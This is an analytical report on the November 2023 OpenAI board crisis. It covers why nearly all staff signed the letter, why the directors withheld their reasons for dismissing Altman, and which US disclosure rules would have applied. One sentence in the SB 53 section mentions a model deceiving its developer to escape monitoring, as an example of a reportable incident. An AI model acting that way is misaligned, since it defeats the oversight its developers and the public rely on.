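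Public messages like these showed employees that their colleagues were unhappy and that everyone else knew it too, which matters to people who are afraid of acting alone. By the time most employees had to decide whether to sign, hundreds of others already had.

Granovetter's model simplifies by assuming that people can see the running total and give every signature the same weight. An OpenAI engineer probably cared more about whether a close colleague or a manager had signed than whether a stranger had. Nobody measured the employees' thresholds. The speed of the signing fits a cascade, but it would also fit a staff in which nearly everyone had decided over the weekend and was waiting for a letter to sign.

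### Why did nearly everyone sign?

About 97% of the staff signed the letter. Altman's supporters could take that as a vote of confidence in him, while his critics have attributed it to the tender offer or to fear.

Some employees were certainly loyal to Altman. Scott's message about the "whole horde" is good evidence, because it describes what employees were saying privately before there was a letter to sign. But two of the most senior signatories, Murati and Ilya Sutskever, had recently helped make the case against him, so their signatures did not mean that they trusted him.

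The staff's unity did not last long. By May 2024, after a run of departures, Fortune (2024) was asking whether anyone was left to push for safety at OpenAI. Since so few employees had refused to sign the staff letter in November 2023, some of those who later left had probably signed it. They may have changed their minds in between, so their departures are weak evidence of what they thought at the time.

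Altman and Brockman may have recruited some support themselves. In a video deposition that Musk's lawyers played at the trial, Tasha McCauley said the directors had heard reports that the two men were calling employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Her account was secondhand, and it is not clear how many calls there were or whether they persuaded anybody. Scott described employees contacting Altman and Brockman instead, but both could easily have happened in the same weekend.

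Belief in OpenAI's mission is another plausible motive. Sutskever said he had signed to save OpenAI from destruction, and called his change of sides "a Hail Mary". An employee could think that Altman had behaved badly and still believe that the world would be worse off without OpenAI. Threatening to take a nonprofit's work to Microsoft is a little odd as a way to defend its mission, but it makes more sense if the signatories expected the threat to succeed and never planned to leave. Not everyone who cared about safety welcomed the outcome. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned that the new directors had less safety experience than those they replaced.

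The financial explanation fits the timing of the tender and the sums involved. According to Best of AI, OpenAI's base salaries typically started at $300,000, and equity packages were worth about $2 million over four years. Business Insider reported that a group of longtime employees, who had the most influence and the most money at stake, drafted the letter. But employees in their first year had no vested units, so they presumably could not take part in the tender, although they still had an interest in their units' future value.

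Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever in the 2025 deposition whether, on the Saturday after the dismissal, he had been concerned about losing his equity. He answered, "I was not concerned." Sutskever's own lawyer then told him not to reveal what he thought the equity was worth. The answer is evidence against a purely financial explanation of his conduct, but it concerns a day before the letter existed, and his position was so unusual that it is hard to generalise from him to the other 746 signatories.

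Employees on work visas had more to lose by resigning than most of their colleagues, because their right to work in the United States was tied to OpenAI. Several posted that they had signed anyway, including Boris Power, the head of applied research, who wrote that he would lose his research visa if he resigned. This makes it difficult to argue that everybody signed out of caution. But signing alone did not endanger Power's visa, and anyone who expected the board to give in would have thought the risk small. Announcing the risk publicly also made the threat to resign look more serious, and perhaps encouraged others to sign.

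The letter is mostly about the board's conduct. Even Emmett Shear, whom the board had chosen as chief executive, agreed that it had handled the dismissal and its communications "very badly". When the executives gave the board a 30-minute ultimatum, they would apparently have accepted an explanation instead of the directors' resignations. An explanation would have been no use to people who cared only about Altman or the tender. But the executives may have made that offer because they were sure the board could not give a good explanation, and Monday's letter demanded resignations without asking for reasons.

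Toner has emphasised employees' fear of retaliation. Zeff (2024), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*, reported an interview in which she said that employees had faced a false choice between Altman's return and OpenAI's destruction, with the tender money at stake. She added that people were "really afraid of what might happen to them" if they opposed Altman, because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Toner had voted for the dismissal and had an interest in explaining away the staff's opposition to it. Still, the Business Insider report, which drew on current and former staff rather than directors, also mentions employees who felt pressured to sign.

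A commenter in the forum discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign* described how such pressure might work without any threats. If Altman returned, the few people who had not signed would in effect be publicly listed as employees who disliked the boss. The commenter was speculating, but the idea fits the threshold model well. Fear of Altman does not explain the earliest signatures well, since he had lost his job and the board was still in charge. It better explains those from later in the day, when several hundred people had signed and his return looked more likely. Someone who would have preferred to stay out of the dispute could then have found it safer to sign than to be among the last holdouts.

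The number of signatures cannot show how many people held each motive, because employees who were loyal, frightened or hoping to sell units all signed the same text, and many probably had several reasons at once. The total also depended on the order in which people signed. Granovetter warned that it is hazardous to infer individuals' dispositions from what a crowd does, since two nearly identical crowds can behave very differently.

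A secret ballot would have been more informative, as would a record of when each employee signed and what they stood to gain from the tender. The employees' later behaviour helps little, because the settlement gave them almost everything together, with Altman returning, the company surviving and the tender going ahead. Separating loyalty from money would require knowing what they would have done if Thrive had promised to buy their units at the full price whoever was chief executive.

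## Why did the board not explain the dismissal?

The directors who dismissed Altman eventually gave their reasons. Helen Toner described several in a podcast in May 2024, and she, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever gave more under oath in 2025 and 2026. They knew nearly all of this when they dismissed him on 17 November 2023. They have said much less about why they did not disclose it then, so any explanation relies on scattered testimony, press reports and a fair amount of inference.

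### What the staff heard in November 2023

In its notice on Friday, the board accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no example. At the all-staff meeting that followed, Sutskever defended the dismissal as keeping OpenAI to its mission of building AGI for everyone's benefit. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, published the following Monday, reports that some employees took this to mean Altman had been developing the technology too fast.

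On Saturday, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote to employees that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to anything about OpenAI's financial, business, safety, security or privacy practices. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Lightcap was not a director, and it is unclear who had told him this. On Sunday, Emmett Shear, the new chief executive, also ruled out a specific disagreement about safety. He wrote that the board's reasoning was "completely different from that", but did not say what it was.

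The board's statement on Sunday was more forceful than its first. The directors now blamed Altman's behaviour as well as his lack of transparency, but still did not describe any incident.

By Sunday night, employees had a list of specific things Altman had not done, but only a general accusation against him. Platformer argued that these statements together had "all but" exonerated him.

### What the directors said later

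Toner was the first to add anything. After leaving the board, she wrote on X that the decision had been about the directors' ability to supervise OpenAI and that they had not wanted to slow its work down (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam Altman incident*). In a December interview with the Wall Street Journal, she attributed the dismissal to a lack of trust and declined to give details (*The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, reprinted in Kanebridge News).

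Former board member Helen Toner gave details six months after the dismissal on the TED AI Show, and Transformer published the transcript in *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release. He had also presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI without disclosing that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. According to Toner, he gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes and lied to other directors to get her removed. She also said that in October 2023 two executives, whom she did not name, had told the directors about "psychological abuse" and sent them screenshots.

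The fullest list comes from depositions that the court unsealed in January 2026. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes them at length. McCauley agreed under oath that six incidents had contributed to the decision. She was answering yes to a lawyer's questions, so the lawyer chose the incidents, and she did not rank them. The "safety board" in the table is a committee that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review models before release.

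| What the directors alleged | How they knew |
|---|---|
| Altman did not tell the board before releasing ChatGPT | Toner saw screenshots on Twitter |
| He said the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4 | Toner later learned that it had approved only one |
| He did not disclose that a GPT-4 test in India had gone ahead without the safety board's review | Unclear |
| He misrepresented McCauley as saying that Toner should leave the board | Directors compared notes on their conversations with him |
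| He misrepresented the legal department as saying that GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's review | Screenshots from Mira Murati |
| He dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board | They took part in the discussions |

According to Toner's deposition, Altman suggested in April 2023 that Adam D'Angelo should leave the board because of a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product that used AI models from OpenAI's competitors. The directors had already agreed that only a company training its own advanced models would present an unacceptable conflict, and Quora was not doing that. Greg Brockman then offered a different reason for removing D'Angelo. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had become a more active director.

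Her second example is the Startup Fund, which the directors learned about by accident. Other founders and investors asked D'Angelo about it at a dinner. He emailed the board to find out more, and the replies revealed that Altman owned the fund. Altman maintained that he did not benefit from it. In her third example, Altman wanted to contribute several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd's campaign while expecting Hurd to rejoin the board. The independent directors objected, and Altman did not make the contribution.

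These accounts are much more detailed than the first notice, but they make the same accusation. At the 2026 trial, Toner still described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, and said no single action had led to the dismissal, according to live coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes McCauley's testimony that the board's main way of overseeing the for-profit company was "being called into question". This consistency makes it less likely that the directors invented their reasons afterwards. But they had discussed the case together for weeks and all had an interest in defending their decision, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses would be.

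The early and later statements seem to conflict only on safety. Three of McCauley's six incidents involve safety reviews, and a fourth involves a safety expert. Toner's position makes sense if the directors objected that Altman had misinformed them about the reviews, whether or not the products were dangerous. Lightcap's assurance is harder to defend because he had ruled out anything related to safety practices, and the testimony does not support such a broad denial.

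### Protecting Murati

Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about Altman, gives the most direct explanation of the board's silence. She writes, as quoted by Reece (2025), that the directors felt they could not reveal that Murati had supplied some of their most detailed evidence. They had also been relying on Murati to calm the staff while they looked for a permanent chief executive. Hagey's account relies on unnamed sources, but sworn testimony supports much of it. Sutskever said that "most or all" of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

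Murati had reason to be nervous, because one section of Sutskever's memo accused Altman of subtly retaliating after she gave him feedback. She had written down complaints about his management as early as September 2022, in a document she apparently shared with him. It described a "constant panic" about projects and people, and asked him to raise concerns with her directly. She stood by those criticisms in 2026. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman told different people opposite things, which is close to what the directors alleged. But Field also quotes her as saying that her concerns were "completely management related", so she may never have thought she was building a case for dismissal.

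The press did not report Mira Murati's role in the events for nearly four months. Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter, announced in March that she had approached the board about Altman's leadership before the dismissal. Fortune (2024), covering her departure that September, cited the Times as reporting that the board had relied partly on her criticism.

Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI #12* that the need to protect Murati cannot explain why the directors kept their reasons from her. On his reading of Hagey, they asked her to become interim chief executive without telling her why they had fired Altman. If so, they told her within about two days, since in the early hours of Monday she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons".

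Protecting Murati explains why the directors withheld the memo, but not why they withheld everything else. Of the six incidents McCauley confirmed, only the one about GPT-4 Turbo clearly depended on Murati's screenshots. The directors knew from their own experience about the ChatGPT incident, the attempt to remove Toner and the stalled search for a safety expert. They could have announced all three on Friday afternoon without exposing anybody outside the board.

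The incidents the board could safely describe may have seemed too minor on their own. Toner testified that she was not surprised to learn of ChatGPT from Twitter, because she was used to the board not knowing much. The accusations of lying to colleagues and psychological abuse might have shocked employees, but they came from executives who had spoken in confidence.

### A case that was hard to publish

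Toner said in 2024 that Altman could offer an innocuous explanation for any single incident, and that the directors lost trust in him because there were so many incidents. Such a case is difficult to announce because the chief executive can explain away one example, and employees may reasonably ask whether it was the only reason. A board that publishes many examples needs documents, dates and witnesses who will stand by their accounts.

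Sutskever's memo came closest to such a file. In his deposition he agreed that it was 52 pages long, while some press accounts put it at about 70. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman, so the larger figure may include both, though that is a guess. On the first page of the Altman memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He said that D'Angelo had most likely asked for the supporting screenshots, and that he himself thought dismissal was the appropriate response.

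Sutskever acknowledged that he had checked little of what he reported. The memo included a claim that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, a startup investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also had not asked Brockman about a claim that the payments company Stripe had more or less fired Brockman. He said "It didn't occur to me" when asked why he had not spoken to people named in the memo. He named several colleagues whom the directors might want to interview, but did not know whether the directors had spoken to any of them.

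Some of the claims had better support than his methods suggest. He had not asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, about GPT-4 Turbo. But Murati testified that she had compared what Kwon and Altman were telling people and found that they did not match. The Y Combinator claim was easier to dispute. When Toner repeated in 2024 that the firm had fired Altman, Paul Graham, one of its founders, replied that it had not, and that Altman had simply had to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI.

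A public rebuttal like Graham's in the first hours would have hurt the board badly, and would probably also have cast doubt on its better-supported claims. It is not known whether the directors held the memo back for this reason. Sutskever said only that the episode had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge, and that second-hand knowledge should prompt further investigation.

Secrecy made it harder for the directors to check the claims against Altman, because each further interview would have been another chance for him to find out about the plan. Toner said the directors told almost nobody in advance because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak, and he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions he would "find a way to make them disappear". Keeping the plan secret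 allowed the directors to dismiss Altman, but it left them with a file they could not safely show to anyone.

### Lawyers and the risk of a lawsuit

There is little evidence that lawyers told OpenAI's directors to say as little as possible, although this is a common assumption. Lawyers often give that advice about a dismissal, and accusing a famous executive of dishonesty could lead to a defamation suit. Toner said in 2024 that the board's legal team had known about the plan beforehand, but she did not say what the lawyers recommended.

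The directors faced a threat of litigation, since investors were exploring a suit. In his messages to Murati, Altman worried that the board might be preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him. With litigation possible on both sides, caution would have been natural.

But fear of a defamation suit does not fit the directors' conduct very well. Truth is a defence to defamation in the United States, and a public figure such as Altman would also have to prove that the directors knew their statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The directors could have said "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" with fairly little legal risk. Instead, they published a general attack on Altman's honesty, which damaged his reputation, without showing that the accusation was true. Legal caution could explain why they left out the memo's second-hand claims, but the inference that it also explains the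 other omissions is not especially strong.

### Haste and inexperience

Sutskever, who was a member of the board, testified that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". By contrast, Toner said the directors had discussed the decision intensively for several weeks and had been careful and deliberate.

They can both be right if the directors thought hard about whether to dismiss Altman but much less about what would happen next. Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence* describes months of private discussion about him, followed by a secret 15-minute video call on the afternoon before the dismissal. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the staff's apparent willingness to leave and the managers' support for Altman surprised the directors. Sutskever's testimony about his own expectations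 supports this.

The board probably worded the first notice as it did because it expected a calm reception. It would then have had little reason to prepare a detailed defence, particularly if it was counting on a respected executive to reassure the staff. This also explains why the directors did not cite the incidents they knew about first-hand. A wish to protect Murati or a fear of being sued does not explain that omission well.

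This explanation is weaker for the days that followed. By Saturday morning the directors knew they had misjudged the reaction, and they could have quickly written a page about ChatGPT, the Startup Fund and the attempt to remove Toner.

### The talks about Altman's return

By Saturday, the directors had begun negotiating over their own resignations and Altman's return. Fortune (2023) reported on Sunday that the talks had stalled over the board's make-up and role. Altman's overnight messages to Murati also suggest that his return had been a real possibility.

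A board that might have to work with Altman again had good reason not to publish a list of his lies, which would have made his return humiliating for him and embarrassing for the directors who agreed to it. The two sides also seem to have been discussing gestures that depended on some goodwill. Before his reinstatement, Altman offered to apologise to Toner, according to people familiar with the situation, but he never did. The apology would have been for how he had treated her over a paper she co-wrote that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

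The idea that the talks kept the directors from publishing their evidence is also an inference, because none of them has confirmed it in the testimony and interviews described here. It fits Saturday and most of Sunday but fits Sunday night poorly, because by then the directors had chosen Shear and, according to Murati, were convinced that Altman had to go. If the talks alone had held them back, they could have published the evidence then. Instead they published a stronger accusation, again without examples.

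The talks also cannot explain why Toner refused to give details in December, when she had left the board and Altman was back at work. She told the Journal only that looking forward was the best path. The new board had promised an investigation by then, which may have made her cautious.

The board's reasons for not explaining the dismissal therefore seem to have changed over time. On Friday, the directors were unprepared and wanted to protect Murati. Over the weekend, they were also negotiating with Altman, whom they would have had to accuse. From Monday onwards, the people best able to support their case were also on Altman's side.

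### How staff pressure made explaining harder

The directors wrote Friday's notice before anyone had protested, so staff pressure did not cause their first silence. Employees and executives then demanded reasons much more urgently because they opposed the decision. Their demands led the directors to issue a second statement, explain their case to Murati, and later secure an outside investigation in the settlement. But the same pressure also made it harder for the directors to explain the dismissal publicly.

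The most obvious problem was time. The executives gave the board a 30-minute ultimatum, a detail that *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* also takes from Hagey's reporting. Nobody could check a 52-page memo with the people named in it, agree on wording with lawyers and get permission from confidential sources in half an hour. The directors also had a source to protect. Murati had supplied much of the evidence and, if Hagey's account of the meeting is right, was one of the executives demanding it. The directors could not have answered fully without revealing her role to her colleagues.

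Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" its decision, which led to a related deadlock. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner thought Murati was the person who could legitimize the decision, by telling her team about her own part in it.

Murati testified that the board had not been transparent or followed a process that people could trust. She also thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", so announcing that she had helped to cause the crisis would have been a large personal risk. She wanted a credible explanation before she would support the directors, but they needed her support to give one.

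Murati distanced herself further from the board as the pressure grew. When the directors issued their Sunday statement, she texted Satya Nadella that she was not putting her name on it. By Monday, she and Sutskever had both signed the staff letter publicly demanding the directors' resignations. Murati and Sutskever were the board's two most important witnesses, and if the board had published their evidence that day, either might have disowned it or played it down. Toner complained in 2024 that the two executives who came to the board had since tried to "minimize" what they had said.

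Other people named in the memo were also working to bring Altman back. Kwon, whose legal opinion was central to the GPT-4 Turbo allegation, wrote to employees on Saturday night that OpenAI was optimistic about getting Altman and Brockman back, according to Fortune (2023). Lightcap, the supposed source of the Y Combinator story, had told employees earlier that day that there had been no malfeasance.

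The threatened walkout seems to have changed what Sutskever and Murati were willing to say in November 2023 far more than what they believed. Sutskever changed sides to save OpenAI, and both stood by their criticisms of Altman when they testified.

The crisis also made the board's reasons seem irrelevant. Toner said employees faced a choice between Altman's return and OpenAI's destruction. Anyone who accepted that would have had little use for an account of whether Altman misled the board about GPT-4, because even a convincing one could not save the company if he stayed away. Toner was defending her own decision when she said this, but the executives' warnings that weekend and Sutskever's stated reason for changing sides suggest that she described the mood accurately.

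In that atmosphere, both sides used whatever the directors said as ammunition. According to Toner, a lawyer for OpenAI told the directors that they would be in breach of their fiduciary duties if the company fell apart, and that it would be illegal for them not to resign immediately. She called this an intimidation tactic. The legal argument looks weak, because a charity's directors owe their duties to its mission, and a subsidiary's survival is only a means to that. A better argument would have been that directors must consider whether a collapse would harm the mission, which it easily might have.

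Toner answered that the company's collapse "would actually be consistent with the mission". She later explained that she had meant only that OpenAI's existence was not, by definition, necessary for AGI to benefit humanity, and she said the directors had worked hard to keep the company going. Her answer was defensible as a description of the nonprofit's legal purpose, but it was a disastrous thing to tell executives who feared for their life's work. Within two days, employees were citing the remark in the staff letter as evidence that the directors were unfit. After seeing that, the directors would have had good reason to say less.

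### Would an explanation on the first day have changed the outcome?

The directors could plausibly have saved their decision by publishing a page or two on Friday afternoon about the incidents they knew of first-hand and telling the executives the rest in private. At that point Microsoft had not made its offer, the staff had not written their letter, and many employees had probably not made up their minds. The executives would apparently have accepted an explanation instead of the board's resignation, and employees later complained in the letter about the lack of written evidence.

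Mowshowitz roughly agrees. He thinks Murati turned on the board largely because the directors communicated so badly, that the employees followed her, and that Altman won because his opponents made mistakes. The threshold model makes this plausible, since a few senior people who hesitate at the start can stop a cascade that would otherwise include almost everyone. If Murati and Sutskever, OpenAI's chief technology officer and chief scientist, had both told the staff on Friday what they had told the directors, employees could not easily have dismissed them as outsiders who did not understand the company.

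Platformer, by contrast, argued during the crisis that Altman was so popular that the board would have lost even if it had communicated effectively. Microsoft and the investors would still have wanted him back, and the tender offer would still have been in danger. Employees would have heard Altman's side of each story within the hour, and several of the incidents sound forgivable in isolation. For example, not telling the board about ChatGPT seems less serious given that OpenAI released it as a low-key research preview that few people expected to become so popular.

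The best evidence for this view is that Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter. They knew more about the case against Altman than any other employee, and Murati had just heard the directors' full reasoning. If the complete evidence was not enough to keep the two people who supplied it on the board's side, a summary would hardly have persuaded 700 people who liked Altman and had money at stake.

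However, Murati and Sutskever changed sides when they thought OpenAI was about to collapse, and it was close to collapse because staff were threatening to leave. Their behaviour on Monday shows that the reasons could not outweigh a revolt already under way, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the revolt would have grown so large if employees had heard the reasons before it began.

The directors probably did not explain the dismissal because they lacked Murati's public support. A statement signed only by them would have started an argument about whether a few undisclosed facts justified firing a successful chief executive, and Altman would have been well placed to win it. One that Murati endorsed in front of her staff would have had a much better chance of succeeding. The directors had built their plan around her support, but according to Toner, she wanted them to justify the decision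 before she gave it. They seem not to have settled this with her before they dismissed Altman.

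## What must a lab's board disclose, and to whom?

American law did not require OpenAI's directors to tell Murati, the staff or the public why they had dismissed Altman. They had to file a tax return each year and answer any questions from an attorney general. If OpenAI had been a listed company, they would have had to report the dismissal within four business days, but the rule on chief executives would not have required them to give a reason. Altman was also a director, and the rule on directors who lose their seats is stricter.

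### The public tax return

Most large American charities file an annual return, Form 990, with the IRS. Anyone can ask to see the return within three years of its filing. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), some people rely on the form as their "primary or sole source of information" about an organisation.

The form is mostly about money, but one part covers governance. A charity must describe significant changes to its certificate or bylaws, such as a change in the number or powers of its directors. It must also state whether the board kept a record of every meeting and written decision. That record should show what was decided, when, and by whom. It need not give reasons, and the charity does not attach it to the form. Federal tax law also does not require a charity to publish its bylaws, unless they were part of a public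 filing such as its application for tax exemption.

The IRS's *Form 990, Part VI* explains that the tax code generally does not require the policies covered by the form's governance questions, so a charity can answer many of them with just "no". Even a "yes" may reveal little. In an earlier return, OpenAI described its monitoring of conflicts of interest in one sentence, saying that the secretary reminded directors and officers of the policy every year and answered their questions.

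Form 990 does not require a charity to explain why a chief executive or director left. The charity must list everyone who served as an officer or director during the year, with their pay, and a separate schedule covers severance.

OpenAI's tax return for 2023 shows how little these filings disclose. Altman signed the *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* as director, president and chief executive on 13 November 2024, almost a year after his dismissal. The front page lists three voting directors, all independent. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a database page based on the returns, lists 13 officers and directors for the year. Eleven of the names have a reference to a schedule of supplementary notes. D'Angelo and the treasurer do not, apparently because their positions had not changed. Emmett Shear is listed as chief executive, with pay of $3,720, but Murati is not listed. Fortune's (2024)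 story on the filing was mostly about salaries.

### What attorneys general can demand

An attorney general can ask a charity for much more than its tax return contains. Section 12588 of California's Government Code lets the state's attorney general investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes and require people to produce records under oath. The attorney general can then sue to enforce the charity's obligations. Charities that hold assets in California also register with the attorney general's office and renew each year, usually attaching Form 990. These filings are public, but charities don't have to explain in them why an executive left.

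Delaware's attorney general can subpoena witnesses and evidence, and can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to hold a charity's directors to their duties. In an extreme case the attorney general can ask the court to revoke the charter of a corporation that has abused its powers.

All of this depends on an official asking. Directors who dismiss a chief executive do not have to notify either office. If California's attorney general had demanded records in November 2023, the directors would probably have had to hand over Sutskever's memo and the document that ended Altman's employment, except for any legally privileged material. But investigators usually keep such records confidential, so the staff might still have learned nothing.

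### What shareholders can obtain

A shareholder who wants to inspect a Delaware company's records must send a written demand, and can go to court if the company refuses or does not reply within five business days. Since the 2025 amendments, shareholders have mainly been able to inspect formal records, including minutes, materials the board received for its decisions, and directors' questionnaires about their independence. A memo like Sutskever's would arguably count as board material, although he sent it to only three directors. The company may insist that the shareholder keep the records confidential, so other people may not learn what they contain.

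A Delaware public benefit corporation must also send its shareholders a statement, at least every two years, on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, facts relevant to those standards, and an assessment of that progress. The company does not have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

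The board therefore picks the standards by which it reports on itself. Shareholders who doubt its statement can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit, but only if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, a smaller stake worth at least $2 million. The statement does not have to mention executives, so a board could dismiss a chief executive for endangering the mission and leave that out.

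### What a listed company tells the market

A listed company reports major events to investors on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Form 8-K*, normally within four business days. Item 5.02 of the version in force in late 2023 covers changes in leadership. If the chief executive, the president, or the head of finance, accounting or operations "retires, resigns or is terminated", the company must report the departure and its date. It does not have to give a reason or say whether the executive left voluntarily.

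With directors, however, the company must briefly describe the circumstances if it removes one for cause or if one resigns because of a disagreement over its operations, policies or practices. It must give the director a copy of this description by the day it files, and allow the director to reply by letter. It must file any such letter within two business days of receiving it.

The phrase "operations, policies or practices" is fairly broad. SEC staff apply it even to a dispute over leaks and a board's decision to ask a director to resign, citing a 2007 order against Hewlett-Packard. Hewlett-Packard had reported a director's resignation without describing the disagreement behind it.

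A company that wants to sell shares to the public must also publish a prospectus. The usual form, S-1, requires it to describe its directors and executives, their work over the past five years, their pay, their dealings with the company, and which directors are independent. It must also explain shareholders' voting rights and any material risks, so a lab would have to tell investors that a nonprofit or trust could override them. The rules do not specifically require an account of a past dismissal, but the company must add any material facts readers need to avoid being misled, and it is liable for material misstatements and omissions. A lab that had nearly lost its whole staff over a change of chief executive would find it hard to leave that out of its description of the risks.

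The SEC may loosen some of these rules. In November 2026 its *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) proposed changes to several forms, including S-1. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) explains that most companies would report pay for two "named executive officers", the chief executive and the finance chief, instead of five. Item 5.02 also covers departures of named executive officers, so if its wording stayed the same, a listed lab might be able to lose its chief scientist without reporting the departure. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that the existing rules remain in effect and that, if the SEC adopted the change in 2027, companies would first have to follow it in their 2029 proxy statements.

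### What the AI safety laws cover

California and New York have passed disclosure laws specifically for developers of the most advanced AI models. Apart from whistleblower protections, these laws concern the models and their risks.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. According to Brookings, the framework includes internal governance, security for unreleased models and plans for responding to incidents. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* adds that every three months they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services assessments of the risks from using their models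 internally, and that they must not lie about catastrophic risks or how they manage them.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. The definition includes deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Members of the public can also report incidents, but they generally cannot read the reports. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the reports are exempt from California's public records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies.

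New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. The alert adds that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules. Davis Polk reports that developers will have to file disclosures, publish risk documents and report safety incidents once the act is in force. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes late changes that brought the act closer to SB 53. New York adopted the same revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is also California's cap per violation. The maximum for later violations in New York is $3 million.

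Conduct that leads a board to dismiss someone could also put the developer in violation of these laws. If a developer promised in its framework to review every model before release, and its chief executive skipped a review, the developer might have broken the law. The state could then ask about the review, but the developer would not have to explain what it did about the chief executive. SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to report that an executive deceived the board, though it can require a report when a model deceives the developer.

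### Applying the rules to 17 November 2023

The table applies each rule to Altman's dismissal, first at OpenAI as it was and then at a hypothetical OpenAI with publicly traded shares and the same board and bylaws.

| Rule | OpenAI as it was | If OpenAI had been listed |
|---|---|---|
| Form 990 | Names, positions and pay, about a year later | The same, if a charity kept control |
| Attorneys general | Records on demand | The same, if a charity kept control |
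| Shareholder inspection | No shareholders in the charity | Open to a shareholder with a proper purpose |
| Form 8-K, loss of the chief executive | Did not apply | The fact and the date, but no reason |
| Form 8-K, removal of a director for cause | Did not apply | A brief description, with a right of reply |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Did not exist | Did not exist, and would not cover a dismissal today |

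The listed company's deadline would have been Friday 24 November, because Thursday was Thanksgiving. By then Altman had already agreed to return. In practice the company would have issued a press release much sooner, since stock exchanges require prompt announcements of important news. That release could have been shorter than OpenAI's.

Altman's board seat makes the example harder. The board of an ordinary Delaware company cannot remove a director without the shareholders, so most boards in this position would have dismissed him as chief executive and asked him to resign as a director. A listed OpenAI that kept its unusual bylaws could have removed him directly, but would then have had to decide whether the removal was "for cause". Having just accused him of a lack of candour, it could hardly have denied that it was, so it would probably have owed investors a brief description of the circumstances.

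Filing the form might have added little, because it does not require examples or evidence. The sentence about candour that OpenAI published might have been nearly enough to satisfy it. Altman's right of reply could have mattered more, because the company would have had to file his version alongside its own.

A listed OpenAI might have had to disclose more after the settlement than after the dismissal. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board after a dispute over who should run the company, so it might have had to describe that disagreement too. It would also have had to disclose any understanding with other people under which Bret Taylor and Larry Summers became directors, and to file details of the background and pay of each new chief executive, first Murati and then Shear.

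The result also depends on which entity had listed its shares. Investors would be more likely to buy shares in the for-profit company than in anything attached to the charity. If the charity had a separate board, changes to it might not count as changes to the listed company's directors. Investors would then learn that the chief executive had gone, but Item 5.02 would not require disclosure of changes among the board members who made the decision.

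Federal Rule 10b-5 did apply to OpenAI, even though it was a private company. The rule forbids misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities, including private sales such as the tender offer, but it does not impose a general duty to speak. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot use the rule's ban on misleading statements to sue over pure silence, though they can sue over half-truths. Directors who give some of their reasons therefore have to make sure that leaving out the others does not make their statement misleading.

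SB 53's heavier duties would not have applied to OpenAI in 2023, even if the law had existed then. Foley & Lardner, a law firm that analysed the crisis, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $1.6 billion, but the $500 million threshold is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, and OpenAI earned far less than that in 2022.

### What directors may say

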